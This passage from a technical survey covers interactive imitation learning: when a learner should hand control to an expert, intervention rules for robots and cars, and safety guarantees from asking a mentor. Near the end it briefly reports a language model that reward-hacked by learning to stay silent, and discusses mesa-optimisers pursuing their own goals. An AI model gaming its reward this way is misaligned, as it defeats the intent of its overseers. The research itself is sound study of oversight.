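DELPHI would solve the town easily. The expert's value there is 1 everywhere except at the dead end, so it can be described with a single feature. After at most two questions to the expert, DELPHI can drive to any final junction, try both turns, step back and take the one that earns the reward. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which is about learning a policy that can act without further help. DELPHI's final policy has to keep trying actions and stepping back whenever it is in use, which is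 possible for a program with a simulator but not for a car on a real street.

The linearity must also be nearly exact. DELPHI tolerates errors in the value function, or in the simulator's rewards, of order 1/(H√d). For 100 steps and 10 features, that is about 0.003 points in every state.

### Counting disagreements

When the learner can't copy its expert, DAgger's guarantee includes an extra term, which is μH times the rate at which the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert. Li and Zhang also use this disagreement rate to measure misspecification in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*. Their earlier method for the non-convex loss was efficient only for a few special policy classes.

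The newer algorithm, MFTPL-P, works for any finite policy class. It assumes that the learner can sample states from a *covering distribution* d₀, in which every state is at least σ times as common as it is under any policy the learner might use. In each round, the algorithm trains an ensemble of policies, each on all the expert's labels so far plus some states from d₀ labeled with random actions. The random labels keep the ensemble from changing too much in response to the latest data. The ensemble then acts, and the expert labels some of the states it reaches.

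To bring the part of the gap due to regret down to ε, MFTPL-P needs on the order of

$$\frac{\mu^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\sqrt{\frac{A\ln|\Pi|}{\sigma}}$$

labels. With H = 100, two actions, a million policies, σ = 0.01 and a target of 10 points out of 100, this is about 5,300 labels when a mistake costs at most 1 point. On a cliff road, where μ is 100, it is about 53 million.

Li and Zhang suggest controlling the remaining disagreement term by assuming that some policy in Π rarely disagrees with the expert under d₀. If that policy disagrees on a share η of states drawn from d₀, it disagrees on at most η/σ of the states that any of the learner's policies visits, so the term is at most μHη/σ. With η = 0.1%, μ = 1 and the numbers above, this bound is 10 points. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the chance that a policy departs from the expert's action at *any* point in an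 episode. When H is 100, a disagreement rate of 0.1% per step can mean a departure in nearly one episode in ten.

Counting disagreements works well when the learner is almost as capable as its expert. It works poorly for the car at the officer's junction, because every harmless wait counts as a full disagreement. It also leads to the wrong policy in Li and Zhang's skiing example.

The approach works well in practice when the learner is only somewhat too small. Li and Zhang trained simulated walkers and runners using smaller networks than the expert's, with 50 expert labels per round and ten runs per method. A simpler variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, needs no covering distribution and trains each policy in the ensemble on a random resample of the labels. With five policies, it beat both DAgger and behaviour cloning on all four tasks, but took about twice as long to run as DAgger. The gain came from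 the states the ensemble visited. A single policy trained on the ensemble's data did about as well as the ensemble, while averaging five policies trained on DAgger's data hardly helped.

### Cliffs

Li and Zhang's bound includes μ, which measures how much a mistake hurts performance when the expert then repairs it. GUITAR's bound has no such term, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say their analysis is limited because it leaves out how well any policy can recover from its mistakes. On a cliff-like task, no policy can recover from even one mistake, and approximate policy completeness doesn't capture this.

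The reward lost in a fall affects ε_Π indirectly. Suppose the learner has only one policy, which slips on 1% of steps, and the true reward is the only candidate. Over 100 steps, ε_Π is 0.01 beside a wall and 0.37 beside a cliff, so Hε_Π equals the true losses of 1 point and 37 points. On a cliff road of 200 steps, ε_Π rises to 0.57. Hε_Π therefore grows faster than linearly with the horizon on a cliff, because ε_Π itself increases with H.

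The search term, H²ε, is the same for both roads, although the real losses differ. If an imperfect search leaves a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, ε is about 0.001 and the term is 10 points on either road. The real loss is about 5 points beside the cliff and 0.1 beside the wall.

Adding the expert's μ to the bound may not be the right fix. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open whether the expert's ability to recover properly measures difficulty when the learner can't act like the expert. For example, an expert driver who can steer out of any skid has a small μ, but a learner that can't steer the same way can still crash.

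## When should the learner hand control to the expert?

Even a highly skilled expert must take control in time to protect the learner. In basic DAgger, the learner does most of the driving while the expert only labels the right action. This is dangerous on a real road, and it also makes the labels worse because people can't drive well without feedback from the car, as Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Randomly switching control between the learner and the expert doesn't solve this, because the car then seems to the expert to respond late, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*.

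Later methods let the learner practise but give the expert full control when something is likely to go wrong. In *robot-gated* methods, a program decides when to call the expert, who can do other things until then. In *human-gated* methods, the expert watches the learner and decides when to take over.

### Predicted errors and doubt

Zhang and Cho's robot-gated method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ too much from the expert's. The expert takes over when the network predicts that

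$$\|\pi(s)-\pi_E(s)\|^2>\tau$$

The threshold τ was 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was larger than that for about a fifth of the first training images.

SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator, with a program as the expert. A cloned policy drove badly alone but completed every lap when it could hand control to the expert, which it did 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help. DAgger learned more slowly from the same number of labels, drawn at random from its drives.

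The weakness of this rule is that the same steering error can be harmless on an open road and disastrous beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore add a second condition. They train several networks on the same data and call the variance of their proposed actions, σ², the learner's *doubt*. The learner acts only if

$$\|\bar a-a_E\|^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\le\chi$$

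where ā is the networks' average action and a_E is the expert's. The networks tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, and these are more likely to be dangerous because a good expert usually keeps away from danger.

In a simulated pendulum task, with a control formula as the expert, Menda and colleagues repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With the doubt condition alone, none of the 180 training episodes left the region from which the expert could recover, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%. With the steering-error condition alone, some episodes failed at both values of τ they tried, and the learner learned less.

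EnsembleDAgger saves the expert little work, because the expert still supplies an action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this at least avoids the delay while a person decides whether to intervene.

### Letting the driver decide

In HG-DAgger, which is human-gated, the learner drives until the human judges the situation unsafe and turns the wheel. The human brings the car back to safety, then presses a button to return control. Only the human's actions during these recoveries become new training data.

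Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a separate safety driver on board. They started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In the final tests, HG-DAgger's policy never collided or left the road. DAgger's policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. But each policy drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing.

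They also used the takeovers to choose a doubt threshold, a problem that Menda and colleagues had left open. They recorded the learner's doubt whenever the driver took over and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in a state below this threshold than when it started above it.

These driving experiments measure crashes in tests of the learned policies. They provide less evidence about crashes during training, which handing over control is supposed to prevent.

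### Setting a threshold from a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose how often the robot should request help. The robot requests it when a state is novel, as measured by doubt, or risky. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal if it continues alone, discounted so that later success counts for less. Measuring risk catches states that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

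Suppose the budget is 1% and the robot has visited 10,000 states. ThriftyDAgger ranks them by risk and sets the risk threshold so that 100 lie above it. If the hundredth-highest risk is 0.80, the robot will request help whenever the risk exceeds about 0.80. ThriftyDAgger sets the novelty threshold the same way, so the two conditions together can trigger requests in up to 2% of states if no state meets both. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

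The person keeps control until the risk falls below its median over the visited states and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's. This stricter condition keeps control from switching back and forth, but it lengthens each intervention. The table gives averages for the successful training episodes in the simulated ring task, where a person provided the help. The last column shows how often the trained policy succeeded without help in 100 attempts. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer interventions.

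| Method | Interventions per episode | Human steps per episode | Share of steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73% |

A budget of 1% led to human control for 42% of the steps because it limits only how often an intervention starts. ThriftyDAgger's policy also learned from about twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. This probably doesn't explain all of the lead, because a version without the novelty condition used 35.1 human steps per episode and reached only 49%.

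Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning.

However, a budget is a poor safety limit. If 500 of the 10,000 states are dangerous, a threshold set to flag the riskiest 1% flags only 100 of them. If the robot later becomes excellent, the threshold falls along with the risks, so about 1% of states still exceed it.

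### What an interruption costs

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as the number of interventions times the sum of L, the time lost in each switch, and the average length of an intervention. By this formula and the table above, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger only if L is more than about 8 steps, and less than LazyDAgger only if L is more than about 52 steps, which is half an episode.

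Switching control to the expert can disrupt the expert's other work. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs. With SafeDAgger, which interrupted people most often, they were 3.0 tasks and 18 pairs.

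In the HG-DAgger condition, participants watched all three robots continuously instead of playing the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. This suggests that one person can't reliably decide when several robots need help. The robots in this study could wait safely until the person was free, but a car in traffic often can't.

### Confident mistakes

Doubt measures disagreement among the networks, so it misses any mistake they all make. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. The car in front suddenly turned right, and the expert saw the need to intervene, but the learner's doubt stayed below the threshold. Later, on a curve that the learner could handle, its doubt triggered an unnecessary request for help.

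The AIM method learns when the expert would intervene. It trains a score to be −1 for the expert's recorded actions and +1 for the learner's own action wherever the two differ substantially. It also passes high scores back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so the learner can request help before it makes the mistake. Without this step, the trained policy's success rate fell from 82% to 57%.

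Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time and trained it five times. AIM scored 82%, close to the expert's 84%, while ThriftyDAgger scored 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and HG-DAgger 61%. The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one counts the expert's time. Each step the expert spent watching counted against HG-DAgger's budget, so its learner trained on 2,000 steps in total, while AIM's trained on 7,700. The expert was a neural network, which doesn't get tired or react late.

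AIM doesn't fully solve the problem, because its score is also a learned estimate and can be wrong far from the training data. ThriftyDAgger has a similar weakness. Hoque and colleagues trust its risk estimate only in familiar states and rely on doubt to detect unfamiliar ones. If all the networks output the same wrong action in an unfamiliar state, neither the risk estimate nor doubt is reliable.

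### When people step in

Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during a one-second delay. Zhang and Cho tried training SafeDAgger's safety network to predict errors one second ahead and saw a similar trend, so a robot-gated method can give some warning.

People may also intervene because the robot has stopped making progress, even if its current action isn't wrong. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's current action, measured with a separately trained value function, was almost the same whether or not the person intervened. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress over the steps before an intervention.

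This is a sensible way to supervise a robot arm that is fumbling with a peg, but it would work badly for a car approaching a cliff, because the car makes good progress until it goes over the edge.

### Automating the supervisor

In two systems from 2026, a program takes over most of the interventions. Both build on HiL-SERL, which otherwise relies on a person's corrections. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, have the program step in when progress stalls. They calculate a risk from the robot's estimated value V, which rises towards 1 as it nears success:

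$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{i}\big[\varepsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Here ε is the progress expected at each step, K is the number of recent steps considered, and γ gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and V has stayed at 0.4 for ten steps. Ignoring γ, the shortfall is 0.2 and the risk is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If V had risen by 0.02 at every step, the risk would be zero. A brief dip in V adds little to the risk, so the robot can regrasp an object without triggering an intervention.

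When the risk is too high, UniIntervene searches a memory of past interventions for a similar failure and steers the robot towards the good state that followed that failure. On five real tasks, with three training runs, this reduced human control from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%. The trained policies succeeded in 88 of 100 trials, compared with 81 for HiL-SERL alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the memory comes from earlier human interventions, so people do some of the work before training starts.

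*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) learns to choose among three options during training instead of waiting for progress to stall. The options are the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a program that combines ready-made movements for the task. The system learns to estimate how well each option would turn out and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. It chooses again each time an option ends, so it also learns when to give control back. It receives a small penalty whenever it uses the controller or the program. A helper that works well could still prevent the policy from ever practising, so the system regularly makes the policy work alone for a while. These unassisted periods get longer if the policy keeps up with the demonstration and stays near the demonstrated path several times in a row.

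The table shows averages over five real tasks. AutoSERL is another automated method, which guides the robot using a single demonstration.

| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

This greatly reduces hands-on work, but a person still has to be ready to override the robot for safety, and the 0.8% doesn't include time spent watching. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, also caution that fewer interventions can make a robot less safe if it doesn't get the help it needs.

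Intervention rates are hard to compare across studies. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HiL-SERL's operator controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in Deng and colleagues' experiment and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues'. Yet both experiments used the same model of arm, and the policy succeeded 85% of the time in each.

### Imperfect and skewed corrections

HG-DAgger treats every human correction as an example to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations and often took a different approach from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) reports that corrections to humanoid robots can be hesitant or wrong, because a whole body with dexterous hands is hard to control remotely. Its method learns a value function from mixed-quality data and uses it to extract a better policy.

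Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, treats corrections mainly as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus, b, to the reward for each step under human control. With a single value function, the bonus would spread back to earlier states, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that a person would rescue it. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value functions and trains the one that guides the policy towards the target

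$$r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where Q_task, the estimate of future reward, never includes the bonus. As interventions become rarer, so do the bonuses.

When one person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. On a two-armed robot, it put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 trials, while the best alternative never succeeded.

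Human-gated data also come only from states where someone chose to intervene. Concentrating labels on difficult states can help, as SafeDAgger's results suggest. But Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that during a long takeover, the person may lead the robot far from the states it would reach by itself. The labels then contain little information about how to recover from the robot's own small errors.

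The noise injection that Zhang and colleagues tested can supply recovery data without letting a poor policy act. DART, an algorithm from 2017, matches the noise to the learner's errors. If e_t is the difference between the learner's action and the expert's at step t, a vector with one entry per control, the noise has covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac{w}{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[e_te_t^{\top}\big]$$

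where T is the number of steps, tr adds up the diagonal entries and w is the squared error per step expected from the final policy. Suppose the learner's average squared error is 0.03 in steering and 0.01 in acceleration, the two errors are unrelated, and w is 0.02. The noise then has a variance of 0.015 in steering and 0.005 in acceleration, so the expert demonstrates more recoveries from the kind of error the learner makes most.

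DART requires the expert to work against the noise, and someone has to choose w. Wang and Kantor instead add the noise to recorded corrections. They estimate the learner's error in a simulator, shift the recorded states by a similar amount and have a program calculate a short path back to the recorded route. That path is easy to calculate for an arm that accepts joint positions as commands, but a skidding car may have no simple path back.

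In a simulated flat maze-like task with a path planner as the expert, behaviour cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. After five rounds of corrections, HG-DAgger reached 87.3%, and adding the noise raised this to 89.3%. The best amount of noise fell as the policy improved, which is a reason to keep recalculating it.

The gain was larger when an arm had to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room. Most failures there were collisions within the first second, so the expert had little chance to intervene, and HG-DAgger did no better than cloning. Adding noise to the same corrections raised success from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round. After two rounds, success was 58.1% without noise and 63.4% with it, a difference well within the variation between the three training runs.

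## How much help does a guarantee of safety require?

Rules based on doubt, risk or stalled progress can determine when the expert takes over, but none of them guarantees that the learner will avoid an irreversible mistake. A low risk at each step isn't enough, because risk accumulates over steps just as it does over episodes. If each unassisted step has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the learner has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without it. At the same risk per step, a ten-minute drive with 6,000 decisions would end safely only about once in 400 attempts.

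An expert who never causes harm could take some of the steps. But if each of the learner's own steps carries the same 0.1% risk, the expert would have to take 990 out of 1,000 to give the car a 99% chance of finishing without harm. For the expert to take fewer steps, the learner must act alone only where its risk is far below 0.1%.

### Why ordinary guarantees allow fatal mistakes

Learning theory usually guarantees that the average regret per step goes to zero. A typical bound on total regret after T steps is √T points, which is 1,000 points after a million steps, or 0.001 points per step. That is a good result if each lost point is a clumsy turn, but the same bound would allow 1,000 fatal crashes. Safety requires the total risk to go to zero as T grows, so the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T.

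Most guarantees rule out fatal mistakes by assumption. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that theorists usually bound the rewards, return the learner to the start after each episode, or assume that it can reach any state from any other. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes another approach, which compares the learner only with the best it could still do after its earlier mistakes. Once a car is at the bottom of a cliff, every policy does equally badly, so the learner incurs no further regret.

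Without such assumptions, trial and error can't work. In Kosoy's example, one action earns a point at every step, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state where no action ever earns a point again. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner with no information about which world it is in has to try one of the actions, and no algorithm does well in both worlds.

Kosoy solves this by letting the learner hand individual decisions to an expert who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the expert. It takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the expert might take that action too. The learner can end up doing much better than the expert, even if the expert is quite poor.

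The bound is weak in practice, though. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, it gives no guarantee unless the learner plans at least about a trillion steps ahead, or roughly 3,000 years at ten steps a second. It also assumes a finite number of states, whereas a real car never encounters exactly the same scene twice.

### When asking can't help enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many states. At each step, the learner sees a state s_t and either acts or asks the expert, whom they call a mentor. The payoff μ_t(s_t, a_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of getting through all T steps, and the regret is

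$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi_E(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The goal is for both this and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero as T grows. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people can observe whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner cannot guarantee safety if the share of steps on which it asks the expert for help goes to zero. In the worst case, its regret then goes to 1, which means the expert is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

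Their construction is like a two-lane road with 10,000 stretches. On each stretch, one lane is completely safe. The other is safe at both ends, but in the middle it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal crash at each step. A learner that takes a million steps spread evenly along the road and asks 1,000 questions finds out the safe lane on at most 1,000 stretches. It has to guess on the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong, so it spends about 450,000 steps in the wrong lane, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per step. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. Knowing the route in advance doesn't help, because the learner can't infer the safe lane on one stretch from an answer about another.

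### What makes the guarantee possible

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two main assumptions. One is that the expert's policy belongs to a known class Π that is simple enough to learn. They measure this by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in Π produce every possible combination of two actions. The road has a VC dimension of 10,000, and the proof lets this number grow with T. If the expert always keeps left up to some point and right after it, the VC dimension is 1, because learning that left is correct in one place shows that it is correct everywhere before it. The other assumption is that the states do not concentrate too heavily in any one region. This second assumption is unnecessary if Π is simple by a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, in which case an adversary may even choose the states.

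The other assumption is *local generalisation*, which says that copying what the expert did in a similar state is almost as safe as asking again:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi_E(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi_E(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Here s′ is the earlier state, and L limits how quickly the risk can rise with distance. Whether this limit holds depends on how the learner measures similarity. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, size in millimetres is the wrong measure of similarity.

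The 2025 algorithm, which refines the one from 2024, works like this at each step:

1. The learner draws a policy from Π according to its current weights, and that policy proposes an action.
2. The learner looks through the earlier unfamiliar states where it asked for help and the expert chose *that same action*, and finds the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold r, it asks and does what the expert does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
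4. With a small fixed probability, it also asks at random and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.

Suppose r is 0.1, the nearest state in which the expert braked is 0.02 away, and the nearest in which the expert accelerated is 0.3 away. The learner can then brake without asking, but it must ask the expert before accelerating. It may still brake when the expert would have accelerated, but by local generalisation this adds at most 0.1 × L to the risk. The total added risk is at most L × r × (number of wrong actions), and the random questions keep the number of wrong actions small.

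A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions. If n numbers describe each state, covering the state space takes on the order of 1/rⁿ questions. The table shows how both guarantees depend on T and n, with examples for a million steps. It leaves out constants, logarithms, L and the complexity of Π.

| | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk over all T steps | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
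| Questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Example with n = 2 | 0.06 risk, 250,000 questions | 0.10 risk, 100,000 questions |
| Example with n = 10 | 0.52 risk, 720,000 questions | 0.53 risk, 530,000 questions |

When each state is described by ten numbers, the 2025 bound still allows the learner to ask a question at more than half of the steps. The bound falls to one question every ten steps only after 10²² steps. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for a car unless a few measurements capture everything that matters. Part of the problem is that this learner starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded demonstrations could substantially reduce the number of questions.

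### From surviving to doing well

The 2024 regret compares the learner with the expert in the states the *learner* reaches. If the learner has wandered onto a dangerous road, it is compared with an expert who is also on that road. The 2025 work removes this weakness by comparing the total rewards the expert and the learner earn when each runs for T steps from the same start, with no resets. A learner that falls into a trap on the first step therefore loses the reward from all the remaining steps.

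The same algorithm still works. It receives no information about rewards, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. The proof uses this to show that the learner is nearly as likely to be in any given set of states as the expert would be, and therefore earns nearly as much reward. When each step is worth up to 1 point, the total loss over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the loss per step goes to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

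### Asking when plausible models disagree

A learner can also decide when to ask for help without measuring how similar two states are. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give their learner a list of models of the expert, each with a prior weight. The list may be infinite, and the expert may act at random and respond to everything that has happened so far. Whenever the expert acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

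The learner ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For instance, if α is 0.1 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, only the first two models qualify. The third is excluded because its weight, 0.08, is less than 0.1 times the combined weight of the first three, which is 0.098.

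The learner then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability. If one model predicts braking with 90% probability and coasting with 10%, and the other predicts 60% and 40%, the learner brakes with 60% probability, coasts with 10% and asks with 30%. If the true model of the expert is in the top set, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would.

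The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it lets more models into the set and so leads to more disagreement and more questions. With θ_t as the probability of asking at step t and A as the number of actions, the bound is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

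Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking, θ_t, has to go to zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ_t fell like t^(−0.4), there would be about 6,600 questions in the first million steps and more after that. In general, the number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), however many numbers describe a state.

The constant is enormous because α has to be well below w, the prior weight of the true model. For a fixed level of safety, the bound grows like 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of questions to the expert to raise w. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining weight, 20 answers would raise w about a million-fold. This approach fails if the wrong models agree with the expert at first and differ only later.

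In a toy example, the learner did far better than the bound. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave if the choices stopped fitting their tastes. There were about 530,000 possible models of the expert, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked about 487 questions per run, roughly one for every 25 client requests, and no client left.

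### Events the expert would rarely cause

If the expert takes an action with probability q, the learner takes it on its own with probability at most q. The learner also asks the expert with probability θ_t, which adds θ_t × q to the action's probability. So each step multiplies the probability of a given course of events, relative to its probability under the expert, by at most 1 + θ_t. If θ_t stays at 1% for 1,000 steps, the total factor is at most 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. An accident with a one in a billion chance under the expert would then have at most about a one in 48,000 chance, as long as the true model stays in the top set.

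Cohen and colleagues prove a general version without assuming anything about θ_t. The learner's chance of causing an event goes to zero as the expert's does, but extremely slowly. With the toy example's constants and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the expert's chance has more than a billion billion zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the guarantee is useful for events the expert would *never* cause, because the learner never causes them either if the truth stays in the top set.

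### Safe compared with whom?

All of these guarantees depend on the expert. If the expert has a 0.1% chance of a fatal crash at each step, a learner with zero regret in Plaut and colleagues' sense has the same 37% chance as the expert of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need an expert who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one. Kosoy's learner can come to earn much more reward than its expert, but only because the expert never enters a trap.

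The guarantees also assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner considers. Without this assumption, the Bayesian learner's top models can all be wrong in the same way, and it asks for help only when they disagree. If they all give a 10% probability to something the expert never does, the learner does it 10% of the time without asking. Cohen and colleagues think the learner may keep some protection if one model is close enough to the truth, but they haven't proved it.

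The distance test doesn't depend on the policy class Π, so the learner still asks in unfamiliar places and each wrong action still adds at most L × r to the risk. But there may be many more wrong actions. Suppose n = 2, L = 1 and the best policy in Π disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of a million steps. That is 1,000 wrong actions, so at r = 0.01 the bound on the added risk is 10, which is too large to guarantee safety. Reducing r to 0.0001 would lower the bound to 0.1, but covering the state space could then take 100 million answers. That is more than the number of steps, so the bound on questions would no longer rule out asking at every step.

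Neither test helps a car that can't perceive an officer's wave. Scenes that differ only in the wave are at distance zero from each other, so once the expert has driven through one, the car may drive through another where the officer is signalling it to stop. To the Bayesian learner, an expert who obeys the officer looks like one who acts at random. Once its models assign the same probabilities to the expert's actions, the learner chooses at random with those probabilities instead of asking for help. Plaut and colleagues assume full observability, and this example shows that safety can depend on it.

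### What the algorithms cost to run

Nobody can yet run either kind of algorithm on a realistic task. The 2024 algorithm from Plaut and colleagues stores a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of Π. For a million steps, n = 2 and a VC dimension of 5, the upper bound on the size of that approximation is about 10³² policies. Both versions also need to measure the distance between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

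The Bayesian learner has to keep track of every plausible model of the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call this intractable and leave open how to approximate it. An ensemble of networks, like those robot-gated methods use to measure doubt, might be progress toward an approximation. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models.

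### Adding practice to a safe imitator

The same work covers a learner that practises for reward but has to stay close to an imitation of a trusted expert. Developers of language models commonly enforce this by limiting the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence the learner's behaviour gives that it isn't the imitator. A limit of 10 allows the learner to always produce a kind of conversation that the imitator produces only once in 22,000 conversations.

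This is risky because an ordinary imitator gives some probability to actions the expert would never take. In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because empty replies from the student counted as neutral. When another model compared the conversations at a budget of 20, it chose the original imitator's 89% of the time.

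The imitator that asks for help would avoid this in theory. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, so a learner that stays within budget of the imitator also stays within budget of the expert. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because they lacked a practical approximation.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the imitation algorithm, proposes asking for help as a defence against *mesa-optimisers*, learned programs that pursue their own goals. Such a program can't make the learner more likely than the expert to take an action, because the true model's lower probability caps the learner's. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction. Their claim is broader than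 the theorems support, because the theorems cover only an imitator that asks for help.

### When there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut replace the expert with the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero points. The learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either uses that policy or does nothing. Using the policy earns at most 1 point and can lose any number of points, but the possible loss grows at a limited rate as the situation gets further from familiar ones.

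If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from familiar, even a cautious learner can't find out safely whether acting would help, and no algorithm can make average regret go to zero.

Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only if the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The region grows with the planned number of steps. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation. The approach assumes that abstaining is safe. A robot arm over a table can usually stop moving, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe way to abstain.

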